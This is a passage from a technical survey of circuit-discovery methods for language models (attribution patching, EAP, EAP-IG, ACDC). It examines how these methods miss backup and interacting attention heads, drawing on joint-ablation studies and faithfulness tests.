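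Attribution patching did well on the other important heads. It found 19 of the 20 heads with the largest patching effects and 25 of the top 26. It ranked head 4.11 in 27th place, so 4.11 must be the missing head in both cases. Zhang and Wang observe that the method tends to underestimate heads whose outputs change greatly between the two prompts, where a linear estimate has to extrapolate furthest.

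Syed and colleagues found much weaker agreement for edges. On the Docstring task, they plotted EAP scores against measured patching effects and got an $R^2$ of 0.27. The fitted line had a slope of 0.531, which they interpret as EAP overestimating effects by about a factor of two. Noise in the estimates could also have flattened the line. In several outliers they examined, the effect grew quickly at first and then levelled off as they moved from the clean to the corrupted activation, so the initial slope overestimated the full effect.

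An overestimated edge can also cause a miss, because it takes one of the $k$ places in the circuit. Syed and colleagues suggest running EAP first and then ACDC on the edges it keeps, which improved their Docstring results. ACDC can remove false positives from that smaller graph, but it cannot recover an edge that EAP dropped.

### The Hessian-vector correction

Zhang and Wang correct attribution patching with the second term of the Taylor expansion. For a head whose output changes by $\delta$, the new estimate is

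$$g^\top \delta + \tfrac{1}{2}\, \delta^\top H \delta ,$$

where $H$ contains the second derivatives of the metric with respect to that head's output. The full matrix would be expensive to compute, but the formula needs only the product $H\delta$, which takes one additional backward pass.

The second derivatives have to cover the whole network after the patched component. For MLP neurons, the curvature of the neuron's own activation function is a poor substitute. Zhang and Wang found almost no correlation between it and the curvature of the whole network, which was 2 to 66 times as large. Correcting with the activation function's curvature alone gave errors above 750%, much worse than no correction.

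For head 4.11, the full correction raised the estimated effect from 0.174 to 0.404 and the head's rank from 27th to 12th. The corrected estimate is still only about half the measured effect. Second derivatives at the clean activation are not enough to estimate the effect of a large patch accurately, so the paper also divides the patch into several smaller steps and repeats the calculation at each one.

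The table gives the average error for the five components with the largest patching effects, as a percentage of the range of the measured effects. "Factual" prompts ask the model to complete a fact. The last column comes from averaging the gradient while only one head moves from its clean to its corrupted output. This method was too slow to run on Llama-3.1-8B.

| Model and prompts | Attribution patching | Correction in one step | Correction in five steps | Average gradient, one head moving |
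|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, IOI | 18.1 | 12.0 | 3.0 | 3.3 |
| Pythia-410M, IOI | 22.3 | 47.5 | 18.0 | 17.3 |
| Gemma-2-2B, factual | 51.7 | 43.2 | 40.7 | 40.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, IOI | 19.8 | 8.4 | 3.5 | – |

Five steps reduced the error by more than 80% on IOI in GPT-2 and Llama. In Pythia-410M, a single step more than doubled the error because the correction overshot, and five steps improved only modestly on the original. On factual prompts, the errors stayed above 40% for both multi-step methods. This is surprising for the last column, because averaging one head's gradient should converge on its exact patching effect with more steps, though ten steps may have been too few.

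Zhang and Wang also offer a reliability score, the size of the correction divided by the size of the original estimate. A high score means that a head's estimate needs correcting. Head 4.11 scored 1.32, well above their threshold of 0.3. Across heads and neurons in Pythia-410M, that threshold flagged 89% of the estimates with an error above 50%, but only 36% of the estimates it flagged had errors that large.

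None of this helps when one head perfectly backs up another. The paper flags an estimate of exactly zero as unreliable, but in the smooth OR gate each head's second derivative is also zero, so the correction leaves the score at zero.

Zhang and Wang leave out the cross terms, which contain the missing information. They state that these terms affect joint patches but not the ranking of single components, and that the number of Hessian-vector products needed to measure them grows with the square of the number of components. Fewer products could be enough, because one product along the change in a single head gives that head's cross terms with all other heads. GPT-2 small has 144 heads, so 144 products would cover every pair.

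Cross terms at the clean run would reveal the OR pair, but they can also be misleadingly small. For the two heads that share attention, the joint effect exceeds the sum of the individual knockout effects by 0.60, but the cross term predicts an excess of only 0.05 because saturation flattens the second derivatives as well as the first.

### Averaging gradients along a path

EAP with integrated gradients (EAP-IG), which Hanna and colleagues introduced, averages gradients over several inputs between the corrupted and clean prompts. It blends the token embeddings of the two prompts in fixed proportions and runs the model on each blend. If $s$ and $s'$ are the clean and corrupted embeddings, the score of an edge is

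$$(z'_u - z_u)^\top\, \frac{1}{m} \sum_{k=1}^{m} \nabla_{\text{input}(v)} L\!\left(s' + \tfrac{k}{m}(s - s')\right).$$

Here $L$ is a loss, such as the negative logit difference, and $m$ is usually 5. The blends were originally meant to handle flat gradients. If the loss barely changes near the clean input but changes sharply further along, at least some of the blends should fall in the steep region. The blends also make the KL divergence usable, because its gradient is zero at the clean input but generally not at the blends.

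For backups, the fact that the blending changes all heads at once matters more than the flat gradient. When both heads of an OR pair are half on, each has a gradient of ½. If the researcher moves only one head and keeps the other on, the gradient stays at zero along the whole path. The table shows the size of the loss that each method predicts for one head of the softmax pair and one head of the OR pair. The values in the last row hold if both heads move in a straight line.

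| Method | Softmax pair | OR pair |
|---|---|---|
| EAP | 0.013 | 0 |
| AtP* query and key correction | 0.151 | 0 |
| Hessian-vector correction, one step | 0.040 | 0 |
| Hessian-vector correction, five steps | 0.143 | 0 |
| Average gradient, one head moving | 0.151 | 0 |
| Average gradient, both heads moving | 0.453 | 0.5 |
| *Measured knockout of one head* | *0.151* | *0* |
| *Measured knockout of both heads* | *0.906* | *1* |

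At best, most of these methods reproduce the effect of knocking out one head. Only the average taken as both heads change together divides their joint effect between them. With the five points that EAP-IG uses, this average comes to 0.41 for one head and 0.40 for the other, slightly less than the exact averages.

Zhang and Wang object that EAP-IG scores include interactions between components and therefore do not measure a head's isolated effect. That objection is fair if the aim is to predict single patches, but including interactions is an advantage in a search for heads that matter only jointly. However, blending two prompts does not move every head's output in a straight line, so the result for the OR pair does not guarantee that EAP-IG finds backups in a real model.

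Hanna and colleagues compared EAP and EAP-IG with patching on six tasks. EAP-IG did not consistently estimate patching effects with less error than EAP. Its scores had a higher linear correlation with those effects, above 0.8 on every task, but EAP's overall ranking of edges was closer to the ranking from patching. EAP-IG's ranking was generally closer only among the top 50 or so edges. One possible reason for the mixed result is that patching one edge and averaging over blended inputs measure different things.

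EAP-IG improved the circuits more clearly. On subject–verb agreement, where GPT-2 small must choose a verb form such as "is" or "are", EAP's circuits failed completely until they had 1,000 edges. Many selected heads had no incoming edges, so Hanna and colleagues removed them, which left nothing in the circuits with 100 and 200 edges. EAP-IG avoided this by giving a high score to the edge from the input to the first MLP. A poor estimate for one essential edge can therefore exclude many heads whose own scores were high enough to be selected.

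On IOI, with the logit difference as the metric, circuits built from exact patching scores quickly recovered more than 80% of the model's performance, while those from EAP and EAP-IG levelled off at about 60%. Exact patching also scores each edge separately, so at least part of this gap must come from the difference between the gradient-based scores and the measured effects.

### Other scoring rules

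GIM, a method by Edin and colleagues, changes how gradients pass through softmax. Zhang and Wang describe it as removing the part of the gradient that reflects self-repair, which occurs when attention moves from one token to another. In the earlier example of two tokens with the same information, a rule that ignores this shift should give a score closer to 0.49, the loss under fixed attention, than to the actual loss of 0.07. GIM can therefore reveal heads whose knockout has little effect because softmax compensates, but it can't reveal every kind of backup.

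A score that leaves out compensation should agree less well with patching, which includes it. In Zhang and Wang's main tests, GIM was significantly worse than ordinary attribution patching on 12 of 13 combinations of model and task. On IOI in GPT-2, GIM's error was 54.7%, compared with 18.1% for attribution patching. They note that GIM is meant to produce faithful circuits, not to predict the effect of patching single heads. In a separate comparison on heads in Pythia-410M, however, GIM reduced the error from 4.4% to 2.6%.

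In that comparison, AtP* had an error of 2.9% and the one-step Hessian-vector correction had an error of 1.0%. The AtP* figure needs some caution because Zhang and Wang wrote their own implementation, and their description of GradDrop differs from the one Kramár and colleagues give.

Zhang and Wang also mention RelP and EAP-GP, two alternative rules that improve circuit faithfulness. RelP replaces gradients with relevance scores, and EAP-GP aims to reduce the effect of saturation, a gradient error. A third method, Guided-AP, patches a few components exactly and uses the results to correct the other estimates. Because these corrections are based on single patches, even a perfectly accurate version would give a perfect backup a score of zero.

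## Joint effects measured in language models

Patching one head cannot reveal a perfect backup, so researchers have to change several heads in the same run, as three studies from 2026 did. The first switched ten heads of GPT-2 small on and off in every combination, the second disabled pairs and groups of heads in a larger chat model, and the third disabled heads together with MLPs. All three found joint effects that differ from the sum of the separate effects. None of them ran ACDC or EAP, so we can only infer what those methods would have missed.

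### Ten heads in every combination

Aghilar and colleagues chose ten heads from the IOI circuit: the three name movers, the four S-inhibition heads, and one head each from the induction, duplicate-token and previous-token classes. They ran all $2^{10} = 1{,}024$ on/off combinations of these heads, disabling a head by replacing its output with its mean over 30 sentences that each contained three different names. For each combination, they averaged the logit difference over 30 IOI prompts. They repeated the experiment with five random draws of prompts, which took about 21 minutes on one CPU.

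For any one head, the other nine can be in 512 states. In a state where the set $C$ of other heads works, the head's gain is the amount by which switching it on raises the logit difference:

$$G_i(C) = v(C \cup \{i\}) - v(C).$$

Aghilar and colleagues describe each head by its smallest gain, its largest gain and its standalone gain, $G_i(\varnothing)$, for which the other nine heads are off:

$$\text{unique} = \min_C G_i(C), \qquad \text{redundant} = G_i(\varnothing) - \min_C G_i(C), \qquad \text{synergistic} = \max_C G_i(C) - G_i(\varnothing).$$

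A head's unique, redundant and synergistic parts add up to its largest gain. Head 10.0, for example, has gains from −0.245 to 0.783 and a standalone gain of −0.235. Its unique part is therefore −0.245, its redundant part 0.010 and its synergistic part 1.018. The table gives the averages over the five draws, in logits.

| Head | Role | Smallest gain (unique) | Standalone gain | Largest gain | Redundant | Synergistic |
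|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9.6 | Name mover | −1.214 | 0.153 | 0.191 | 1.368 | 0.038 |
| 9.9 | Name mover | −0.271 | −0.052 | 0.534 | 0.219 | 0.586 |
| 10.0 | Name mover | −0.245 | −0.235 | 0.783 | 0.010 | 1.018 |
| 7.3 | S-inhibition | 0.135 | 0.222 | 0.652 | 0.087 | 0.430 |
| 7.9 | S-inhibition | 0.366 | 0.457 | 1.130 | 0.091 | 0.673 |
| 8.6 | S-inhibition | 0.320 | 0.467 | 1.815 | 0.147 | 1.348 |
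| 8.10 | S-inhibition | 0.274 | 0.422 | 1.270 | 0.148 | 0.848 |
| 5.5 | Induction | 0.222 | 0.369 | 1.508 | 0.148 | 1.139 |
| 3.0 | Duplicate-token | 0.156 | 0.320 | 1.116 | 0.164 | 0.796 |
| 4.11 | Previous-token | −0.041 | −0.020 | 0.441 | 0.021 | 0.461 |

Aghilar and colleagues highlight heads 10.0, 9.9 and 4.11, which have negative standalone gains but large synergistic parts. They describe these heads as nearly invisible to first-order patching, which changes one head at a time. The known circuit suggests why the heads do nothing useful alone. Heads 10.0 and 9.9 are name movers, and with all four S-inhibition heads off, nothing reduces their attention to "John". Head 4.11 influences the answer through induction heads and then S-inhibition heads, so its signal cannot reach the answer when those heads are off.

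However, the standalone gain is a restoration score, whereas ACDC and EAP rely on knockouts, which can find heads that depend on other heads to work. For example, head 4.11 had one of the largest knockout effects in Zhang and Wang's tests, although attribution patching underestimated it.

"Nearly invisible" is also a doubtful description of head 10.0. Its standalone gain is negative but larger in magnitude than those of heads 7.3 and 9.6. A method that ranks heads by the absolute value of this gain, as EAP ranks edges by the absolute value of their scores, would put 10.0 sixth out of the ten.

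Aghilar and colleagues equate the standalone gain with patching and support this by reporting a perfect rank correlation between the two. They acknowledge that this correlation holds by definition. It confirms that they computed the score correctly but is not evidence about any other kind of patching.

### One favourable state in 512

The synergistic part tends to be large because it depends on the largest of 512 gains. If a head's gains were independent and varied randomly around zero with a standard deviation of 0.1 logits, the largest would be about 0.3 logits on average. Real gains are not independent, but any head gets a positive synergistic part if even one state raises its gain above the standalone value.

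All ten heads have a positive synergistic part, and for nine of them it is at least 0.43. Heads 8.6 and 5.5 have the two largest synergistic parts and also have high standalone gains. A large synergistic part therefore does not distinguish heads that are missed when tested one at a time.

Chance variation between prompts does not explain the large values, because the synergistic parts differed little across the five draws, with standard deviations of at most 0.04. The scores are hard to interpret, however, because a single favourable state can determine each one. Aghilar and colleagues do not report which state produced each maximum, or how often a head's gain came close to it. If ACDC removed whole heads instead of edges, one pass over these ten heads would measure each head's gain in only one of its 512 states. A high maximum shows that the head matters in at least one state, but the search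 may never reach that state.

### Which roles depend on each other

For a pair of heads, Aghilar and colleagues compare the gain from switching on both with the two separate gains, while a set $C$ of the other eight heads works:

$$\Delta_{ij}(C) = v(C \cup \{i,j\}) - v(C \cup \{i\}) - v(C \cup \{j\}) + v(C).$$

When the other eight heads are all off, $\Delta_{ij}$ is the interaction term $m(\{i,j\})$. The pair's synergy is the largest positive value of $\Delta_{ij}$ over all 256 states, and its redundancy is the magnitude of the most negative value. A pair can have both, because two heads may depend on each other in one state and substitute for each other in another.

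The table gives the average synergy and redundancy for each pairing of roles. The last three columns come from a larger analysis of 26 heads.

| Roles | Pairs (10 heads) | Synergy | Redundancy | Pairs (26 heads) | Synergy | Redundancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two name movers | 3 | 0.272 | 0.165 | 6 | 0.203 | 0.236 |
| Name mover, S-inhibition | 12 | 0.203 | 0.166 | 16 | 0.419 | 0.110 |
| Name mover, induction | 3 | 0.201 | 0.203 | 16 | 0.314 | 0.124 |
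| Name mover, duplicate-token | 3 | 0.118 | 0.149 | 12 | 0.198 | 0.136 |
| Name mover, previous-token | 3 | 0.071 | 0.086 | 12 | 0.104 | 0.040 |
| Two S-inhibition heads | 6 | 0.200 | 0.039 | 6 | 0.148 | 0.158 |
| S-inhibition, induction | 4 | 0.383 | 0.003 | 16 | 0.475 | 0.045 |
| S-inhibition, duplicate-token | 4 | 0.266 | 0.000 | 12 | 0.204 | 0.146 |
| S-inhibition, previous-token | 4 | 0.132 | 0.003 | 12 | 0.141 | 0.029 |
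| Induction, duplicate-token | 1 | 0.000 | 0.226 | 12 | 0.198 | 0.244 |
| Induction, previous-token | 1 | 0.282 | 0.000 | 12 | 0.156 | 0.060 |
| Duplicate-token, previous-token | 1 | 0.024 | 0.067 | 9 | 0.040 | 0.074 |

Two results from the ten-head experiment fit the known circuit especially well. Heads 4.11 (previous-token) and 5.5 (induction) have a synergy of 0.282 and a redundancy of 0.000. An AND gate would give this pattern, and the induction head does need the previous-token head's output. Heads 3.0 (duplicate-token) and 5.5 have a synergy of 0.000 and a redundancy of 0.226, which fits an OR gate because they supply the same signal by different routes. Each score is a maximum over 256 states, so a zero means that the interaction did not have that sign in any of them, to three decimal places.

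Other results conflict with Aghilar and colleagues' interpretation. They predicted that heads with the same role would be mainly redundant, and they report that the prediction held. But in the ten-head results, average synergy is higher than redundancy for both the name movers (0.272 versus 0.165) and the S-inhibition heads (0.200 versus 0.039). In their main discussion, they also call the S-inhibition pairs mildly synergistic.

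They also name heads 5.5 and 7.3 as the most synergistic pair, with synergy exceeding redundancy by 0.193. But in the four pairs that combine head 5.5 with an S-inhibition head, synergy exceeds redundancy by 0.380 on average. An average over pairs cannot be higher than the highest value for any pair, so the two figures cannot come from the same calculation.

Even correct averages would not make clear how two name movers relate. A pair could be redundant in 255 states and strongly synergistic in one, and its synergy score would reflect only that one state.

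### From ten heads to 26

In an appendix, Aghilar and colleagues extend the analysis to 26 heads. The list differs slightly from the circuit of Wang and colleagues, adding head 5.6 and including at most seven of their eight backup name movers. The 26 heads have about 67 million combinations, too many to run them all, so the extremes depend on which combinations the method samples. If it misses the relevant combinations, it underestimates a head's largest gain and overestimates its smallest.

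The 26 heads form 325 pairs. Synergy exceeds redundancy in 204 of them and falls short in 121, compared with 35 and 10 in the first experiment. In five of the twelve role pairings, the larger score switches between synergy and redundancy. Pairs of name movers and pairs of S-inhibition heads now have slightly more redundancy than synergy, as Aghilar and colleagues predicted. Adding head 10.10 to the name movers may explain part of their change. But the S-inhibition class has the same four members in both experiments, so its change must come from the larger set of states or from the sampling.

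The standalone gains also change, from 0.467 to 0.017 for head 8.6 and from −0.052 to −0.525 for head 9.9. If every other head in the model had been off in both experiments, these values should have matched apart from small differences between prompts, so the heads outside the chosen ten seem to have stayed on during the first experiment. Head 8.6 has a clear effect on its own when the other 16 heads of the larger set are on, and almost none when they are off.

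Backup heads outside the chosen ten may also explain why head 9.6 never added more than 0.191 logits in the first experiment. Its smallest gain was strongly negative, which Aghilar and colleagues attribute to a known role as a backup or negative name mover. But Wang and colleagues classify it as one of the three ordinary name movers.

The negative name movers, heads 10.7 and 11.10, have the largest standalone gains of the 26 heads. They lower the logit difference in the intact model, but alone they raise it by 1.052 and 1.169. Their smallest gains are −2.016 and −1.532. Copy suppression could explain the reversal. If the damaged model tends to predict "John", a head that suppresses the predicted name lowers the logit of "John" and so raises the logit difference in favour of "Mary". A ranking by standalone gain would put these two heads first without showing that they normally reduce the logit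 difference.

The six heads labelled as backup name movers all have negative standalone gains. Their largest gains range from 0.016 to 0.513, and three of them contribute no more than about 0.11 in any sampled state. Either these three heads matter little, or the sample did not include the states in which the model relies on them most.

### Pairs of heads in a sycophancy study

In their sycophancy study, Jain and colleagues tested Gemma-2-9B-it on 948 situations that put social pressure on the speaker, with system prompts that described different personalities. One personality agrees with people out of warmth, one to win approval, and one to avoid conflict. For the warm personality, they disabled pairs of attention heads and measured the KL divergence from the model's normal output.

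| Heads | Joint divergence | Sum of separate divergences | Ratio | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 22.9 and 22.3 | 0.032 | 0.018 | 1.74 | synergistic |
| 26.6 and 22.9 | 0.018 | 0.012 | 1.51 | synergistic |
| 26.6 and 22.3 | 0.015 | 0.011 | 1.43 | synergistic |
| 22.10 and 22.11 | 0.004 | 0.019 | 0.24 | strongly redundant |
| 22.9 and 18.5 | 0.004 | 0.016 | 0.28 | strongly redundant |
| 22.3 and 18.5 | 0.002 | 0.015 | 0.16 | strongly redundant |

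Because the KL divergence grows with the square of a small logit shift, additive heads can produce every ratio in the table. Suppose disabling either head causes a shift of the same size, and the two shifts simply add. If $\theta$ is the angle between them, then

$$\frac{\text{joint divergence}}{\text{sum of separate divergences}} = 1 + \cos\theta .$$

A ratio of 1.74 requires a cosine of 0.74, so the two heads push the output in broadly similar directions. The ratio of 0.24 requires a cosine of −0.76, so those heads largely oppose each other.

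Heads that do interact would give other values. If two heads have equal shifts in the same direction, the ratios are:

- ½ for heads that need each other, because disabling the second adds nothing to the damage.
- 2 for additive heads.
- More than 2 for heads that can replace each other, with no upper limit for perfect substitutes.

Two heads that cannot work without each other would therefore count as redundant under Jain and colleagues' convention. Heads that can substitute for each other could produce a ratio of 1.74 only if their shifts differ in direction, and the ratio alone is not enough to distinguish them from two additive heads.

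Jain and colleagues' single-head results slightly strengthen the case for an interaction between heads 22.9 and 22.3. The divergences listed for these heads, 0.008 and 0.007, add up to 0.015, which would raise the ratio to about 2.1. Rounding could still bring the ratio below 2, and the limit of 2 is only an approximation for small shifts. The paper gives neither the number of prompts behind the pair measurements nor an error estimate, so the excess over 2 is weak evidence of an interaction.

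The single-head results also make it unlikely that heads 22.10 and 22.11 are backups for each other. The divergence is 0.005 without head 22.10, 0.011 without head 22.11, and 0.004 without both, so the two heads' effects partly cancel. The other two pairs labelled redundant also have ratios below ½, which is possible only if disabling one head undoes some of the damage from disabling the other.

Jain and colleagues also disabled larger groups of heads, and the results are just as hard to interpret. Disabling their six highest-priority heads together gave a divergence of 0.006 for the warm personality, while the divergences from disabling each head separately summed to 0.032. For the top ten heads, the ratio of joint to summed divergence was 0.96 for the warm personality, 1.48 for the approval-seeking one and 1.27 for the conflict-avoiding one. They take the values above 1 as a sign of dependencies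 between heads. But $n$ additive heads can have any ratio from 0 to $n$, so ten heads could have a ratio of 10 without interacting.

### Heads together with MLPs

The third study, Khemais's *Cross-Layer Interaction under Weight-Space Ablation* (2026), measured interactions in logits, which avoids the problem with the KL divergence. It examined IOI in Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct with five pairs of names. For each pair, Khemais searched the model's 336 heads and 28 MLPs and selected up to six components that restored the answer when patched into a corrupted run.

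Three of the five circuits contained both a head and an MLP. In each of these, Khemais set the first head and the first MLP to zero, separately and then together. The relative interaction is the difference between the joint effect and the sum of the separate effects, divided by the combined size of the separate effects. Khemais also set the whole circuit to zero and measured how much of the original difference between the two prompts remained.

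| Names | Share restored by patching the circuit | Share left after disabling the circuit | Relative interaction of head and MLP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mary, John | 1.000 | 0.245 | 0.124 |
| Alice, Bob | 0.963 | 0.224 | 0.327 |
| Sarah, Tom | 0.999 | 0.168 | 0.066 |
| Anna, Mike | 1.000 | 0.761 | no MLP in the circuit |
| Lucy, Sam | 0.673 | 0.396 | no MLP in the circuit |

The interaction varied in both size and direction. For the first two name pairs, the joint effect was larger than the sum of the separate effects, as it would be for partial substitutes. For Sarah and Tom, it was 0.117 logits smaller than the sum. Khemais found no rule that predicts the direction and describes the results as mixed. The three measurements, each for a single pair of names on the same model, show that such interactions occur but not how common they are.

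The result for Anna and Mike is more relevant to missing heads. Their circuit consists of six heads, and patching them restored the answer completely. But when Khemais disabled all six, 76% of the difference between the prompts remained, so other components must be able to produce most of the behaviour without them. The search left those components out because it stopped at six heads, which were already sufficient. These conclusions are somewhat uncertain because setting heads to zero can disturb a model in ways unrelated to the task.

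Khemais took a larger set of measurements on five small transformers, each with four layers and trained to look up the value paired with a key. The experiment covered 18 sets of components that each span at least two layers, with 80 prompt pairs per set, or 1,440 measurements in total. The analysis starts from what the disabled components add directly to the output. Let $D$ be the amount by which the true effect of disabling them differs from the loss of those direct contributions. Khemais proves that

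$$D = \sum_l D_l + X,$$

where $D_l$ is the same difference when only the components in layer $l$ are disabled, and $X$ is the interaction between layers.

The median size was 0.30 logits for $D$, 0.31 for the sum of the $D_l$, and 0.59 for the interaction $X$. The interaction was about twice as large as the other two, so the sum and the interaction often partly cancelled. In one model, Khemais disabled a head in layer 1 and another in layer 2. The single-layer differences had a median of 3.85 logits but the total had a median of 0.11, so the interaction between the two heads must have cancelled most of the difference.

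In that example, adding the two knockout effects would give a poor estimate of the joint effect, even though the direct contributions predict it well. But testing each head alone was enough to detect it, because Khemais included a component only if patching it alone restored at least 25% of the difference between two prompts. The 1,440 measurements come from 18 sets of components, so they provide far less evidence than 1,440 independent measurements would.

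### What this implies for ACDC and EAP

Of the three studies, the one by Jain and colleagues uses the score closest to ACDC's, because it measures knockouts by KL divergence. Knocking out head 22.9 alone gave a divergence of 0.008, knocking out head 22.3 alone gave 0.007, and knocking out both gave 0.032. Conmy and colleagues ran ACDC on IOI with thresholds of 0.00398 and 0.0575. If ACDC scored whole heads on the sycophancy prompts, the lower threshold would keep both heads. The higher one would drop them, but it also exceeds their joint divergence. A suitable threshold depends on the task, so this comparison only gives a sense of scale.

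The experiment by Aghilar and colleagues could answer the question more directly, at least for ten heads. Its 1,024 values include the score for knocking out each head while the other nine work. They also determine which heads would remain after a search that removes whole heads one at a time based on the logit difference, for any order and threshold. Aghilar and colleagues report neither result in their main experiments or appendix. The data are less useful for EAP, because the experiment only switched heads fully on or off, and gradients depend on the states in between.

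Each head's knockout score must lie between its smallest and largest published gains. For the four S-inhibition heads and heads 5.5 and 3.0, the smallest gain is at least 0.135 logits, so knocking out any one of the six would show an effect, whichever of the other nine heads were working. Heads 3.0 and 5.5 are the clearest pair of substitutes in the experiment, and each reduces the other's effect, but not to zero.

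Of the ten heads, only the three name movers and head 4.11 have ranges that include zero. Zhang and Wang's patching results make a near-zero knockout score unlikely for 4.11. The name movers are the most likely to be missed, because other heads make up for most of the effect of removing them.

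## Why standard evaluations can overlook missing heads

Researchers usually test a circuit for faithfulness by disabling the rest of the model and measuring how closely the circuit alone reproduces the model's behaviour. If either of two heads can do a job, a circuit with only one of them passes this test. To notice the omission, a researcher has to disable the head in the circuit or compare the circuit with a reference that lists both heads.

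### Disabling the same heads in the circuit and the model

Let $H$ be the set of heads in a circuit and $N$ all the heads under study, and let $v(S)$ again be the performance when only the heads in $S$ work. Wang and colleagues call a circuit faithful if $|v(N) - v(H)|$ is small. They add a stricter criterion, completeness, which requires

$$\left| v(N \setminus K) - v(H \setminus K) \right|$$

to be small for every subset $K$ of the circuit. In other words, the model and the circuit should still perform alike after both lose the same heads. A simpler test removes the whole circuit from the model and checks that the behaviour disappears. It covers only the case $K = H$.

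The table applies these tests to circuits that ACDC could return for the earlier gates. Each cell gives the full model's performance, then the circuit's.

| The behaviour needs | Circuit | Nothing else disabled | Whole circuit disabled | One circuit head disabled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A or B | A | 1, 1 | 1, 0 | 1, 0 (without A) |
| any two of A, B and C | A, B | 1, 1 | 0, 0 | 1, 0 (without A) |
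| A, and either B or C | A, B | 1, 1 | 0, 0 | 1, 0 (without B) |

All three circuits are perfectly faithful. Removing the whole circuit reveals the missing head of the OR pair, because B still produces the behaviour without A. It does not reveal the missing head C in the other two rows, because C cannot produce the behaviour without A or B. The completeness test detects the missing head in every row.

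In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) applied the simpler test to 75 circuits that they extracted with ACDC from five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. Each prompt consists of five words, a target word, ten other words and then the first five words again. The model should continue with the target word. Removing the circuit reduced accuracy to 0% in 69 cases and to at most 0.44% in the other six. They treat this as evidence that the circuits are necessary and also call the test "completeness", although it is weaker than Wang and colleagues' test.

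These circuits nevertheless omit many edges that ACDC selected in other runs. For each set of conditions, Bayat Makou and colleagues ran ACDC on three separate samples of prompts. In the 1.4-billion-parameter model, only 21–27% of the edges appeared in all three circuits, yet each circuit did about as well on prompts from the other samples as on its own. The omitted edges could be substitutes for the ones ACDC kept, or each could contribute only a little to a large sum.

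Testing completeness on every subset takes a lot of compute, since a 26-head circuit has about 67 million subsets. Wang and colleagues therefore tested a sample on their IOI circuit. Random subsets and whole classes of heads gave only small differences. They also ran a greedy search, which added one component at a time to $K$ to make the difference as large as possible. It found differences of up to 3.09, or 87% of the model's normal logit difference, so even the manual circuit is incomplete. The sets it found combined heads from several classes and usually had no clear interpretation.

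Wang and colleagues also tested a smaller circuit without the backup and negative name movers. Its logit difference was within 0.1 of the model's, compared with 0.46 for the full circuit, so it scored better on faithfulness. But when they disabled random sets or whole classes of heads in both the model and the smaller circuit, the model performed much better, which showed that the circuit was missing relevant heads.

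A circuit could meet the completeness criterion for every subset of its heads and still omit heads that matter, because the criterion compares the circuit with the circuit plus all omitted heads together. If one omitted head always adds 1 to the logit difference and another always subtracts 1, their effects cancel and the test detects neither.

### Circuits drawn by hand

Conmy and colleagues scored ACDC by how well it separated the edges of manually identified circuits from all other edges. Syed and colleagues used the same measure in 2023 to compare EAP with ACDC on the IOI, Docstring and Greater-Than tasks.

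EAP separated the two groups of edges best on two of the three tasks, and ACDC with the KL divergence did best on the third. On IOI, only six edges outside the manual circuit had an absolute EAP score above 0.25. Syed and colleagues concluded that EAP outperformed all earlier methods because it recovered circuits about as well as ACDC with much less computation.

Comparing automatically found circuits with manually found ones measures how well they agree, but the manual circuits may also have gaps. Conmy and colleagues explain that ACDC automates the patching procedure researchers typically use to find such circuits. If the researchers patched one component at a time, their circuit may lack the same heads that an automated search would miss.

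Suppose the manually identified circuit for an OR pair contains only head A. A search that returns only A gets a perfect score, while one that returns both heads loses points for including B, so the comparison rewards a search for missing a head. A search that returns only B gets the worst possible score, although B works just as well as A.

The IOI circuit includes eight backup name movers, which Wang and colleagues found by disabling three name movers together, so a search scored against this circuit loses credit if it misses the backups. But a joint knockout can only reveal backups for the heads it disables, and the greedy completeness test suggests that the circuit still lacks other components.

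Syed and colleagues acknowledge that errors in human-found circuits add noise to their comparison, and that the comparison can't be made for tasks researchers do not yet understand. For an induction task, Conmy and colleagues did without a reference circuit and plotted each circuit's KL divergence from the full model against its number of edges. Lower is better for both. A circuit does better on this measure if it leaves out a perfect substitute, because including it adds edges without reducing the divergence.

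### Models with known circuits

A researcher can avoid relying on a manual circuit by building a model whose circuit is known in advance. The compiler Tracr turns a short program into the weights of a transformer. InterpBench, released in 2024, is a collection of small transformers trained to make chosen components carry out the steps of a known program. The training also discourages other components from affecting the output. In both cases, omitting a component of the known circuit counts as an error even if every patching method omits it.

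The way researchers disable components still affects which edges the known circuit should include. For the two Tracr models that Conmy and colleagues tested, the reference circuit contained the edges that the program needs when zeros replace everything else. Some of the information the program needs is the same for every input, so replacing an activation with its value on a corrupted prompt preserves that information. The edges that carry it then look unimportant, which helps explain why ACDC recovered these circuits with zeros but not with corrupted values.

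A known circuit can test for missed interactions only if it contains them. If one component carries out each step of a program and nothing can replace it, a perfect score says nothing about backups. The toy transformers of Conmy and colleagues and of Chen and colleagues have built-in OR gates, but they have only two heads feeding each gate. A threshold case would be just as simple to build. If three heads each add 1 to a residual stream $x$, the output

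$$\text{ReLU}(x - 1) - \text{ReLU}(x - 2)$$

is 1 when two or three heads work and 0 otherwise. As with the earlier two-of-three formula, its slope is zero when all three heads are on, so EAP would miss them all, while ACDC would keep two. This model would test both the search methods and the whole-circuit removal test.

Training a network to compute a logical function would not guarantee that we know which circuit it uses. Méloux and colleagues, cited by Bayat Makou and colleagues, checked every candidate circuit in small networks trained on Boolean functions such as AND and OR, and found multiple circuits that made no errors.

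The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (MIB), which Mueller and colleagues introduced in 2025, includes both synthetic models and ordinary language models. For language models without a known circuit, it measures how well circuits of different sizes perform on their own. Zhang and colleagues describe MIB as distinguishing between finding components that improve performance and finding all components with a measurable influence, including harmful ones. This distinction addresses negative name movers, which a search for high performance discards. It does not solve the OR pair problem, because a circuit with one of the two heads already performs like the full model.

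### ACDC and EAP-IG at equal size

Bayat Makou and colleagues also compared ACDC on the copying task with EAP-IG, the version of EAP that averages gradients over blended inputs. They ranked the edges by EAP-IG score and kept as many as ACDC had kept. On the four larger models, the EAP-IG circuits retained 2–15% of the full model's accuracy, while the ACDC circuits retained 79–99%. The table gives average task accuracy, then the results for the smallest EAP-IG circuits that reached half the full model's accuracy.

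| Model size (parameters) | ACDC | EAP-IG, same size | EAP-IG, larger circuit | Size relative to ACDC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70M | 0.42 | 0.24 | 0.36 | 1.5× |
| 160M | 0.92 | 0.15 | 0.49 | 2× |
| 410M | 0.96 | 0.09 | 0.58 | 3× |
| 1B | 0.93 | 0.06 | 0.58 | 3× |
| 1.4B | 0.88 | 0.02 | 0.60 | 5× |

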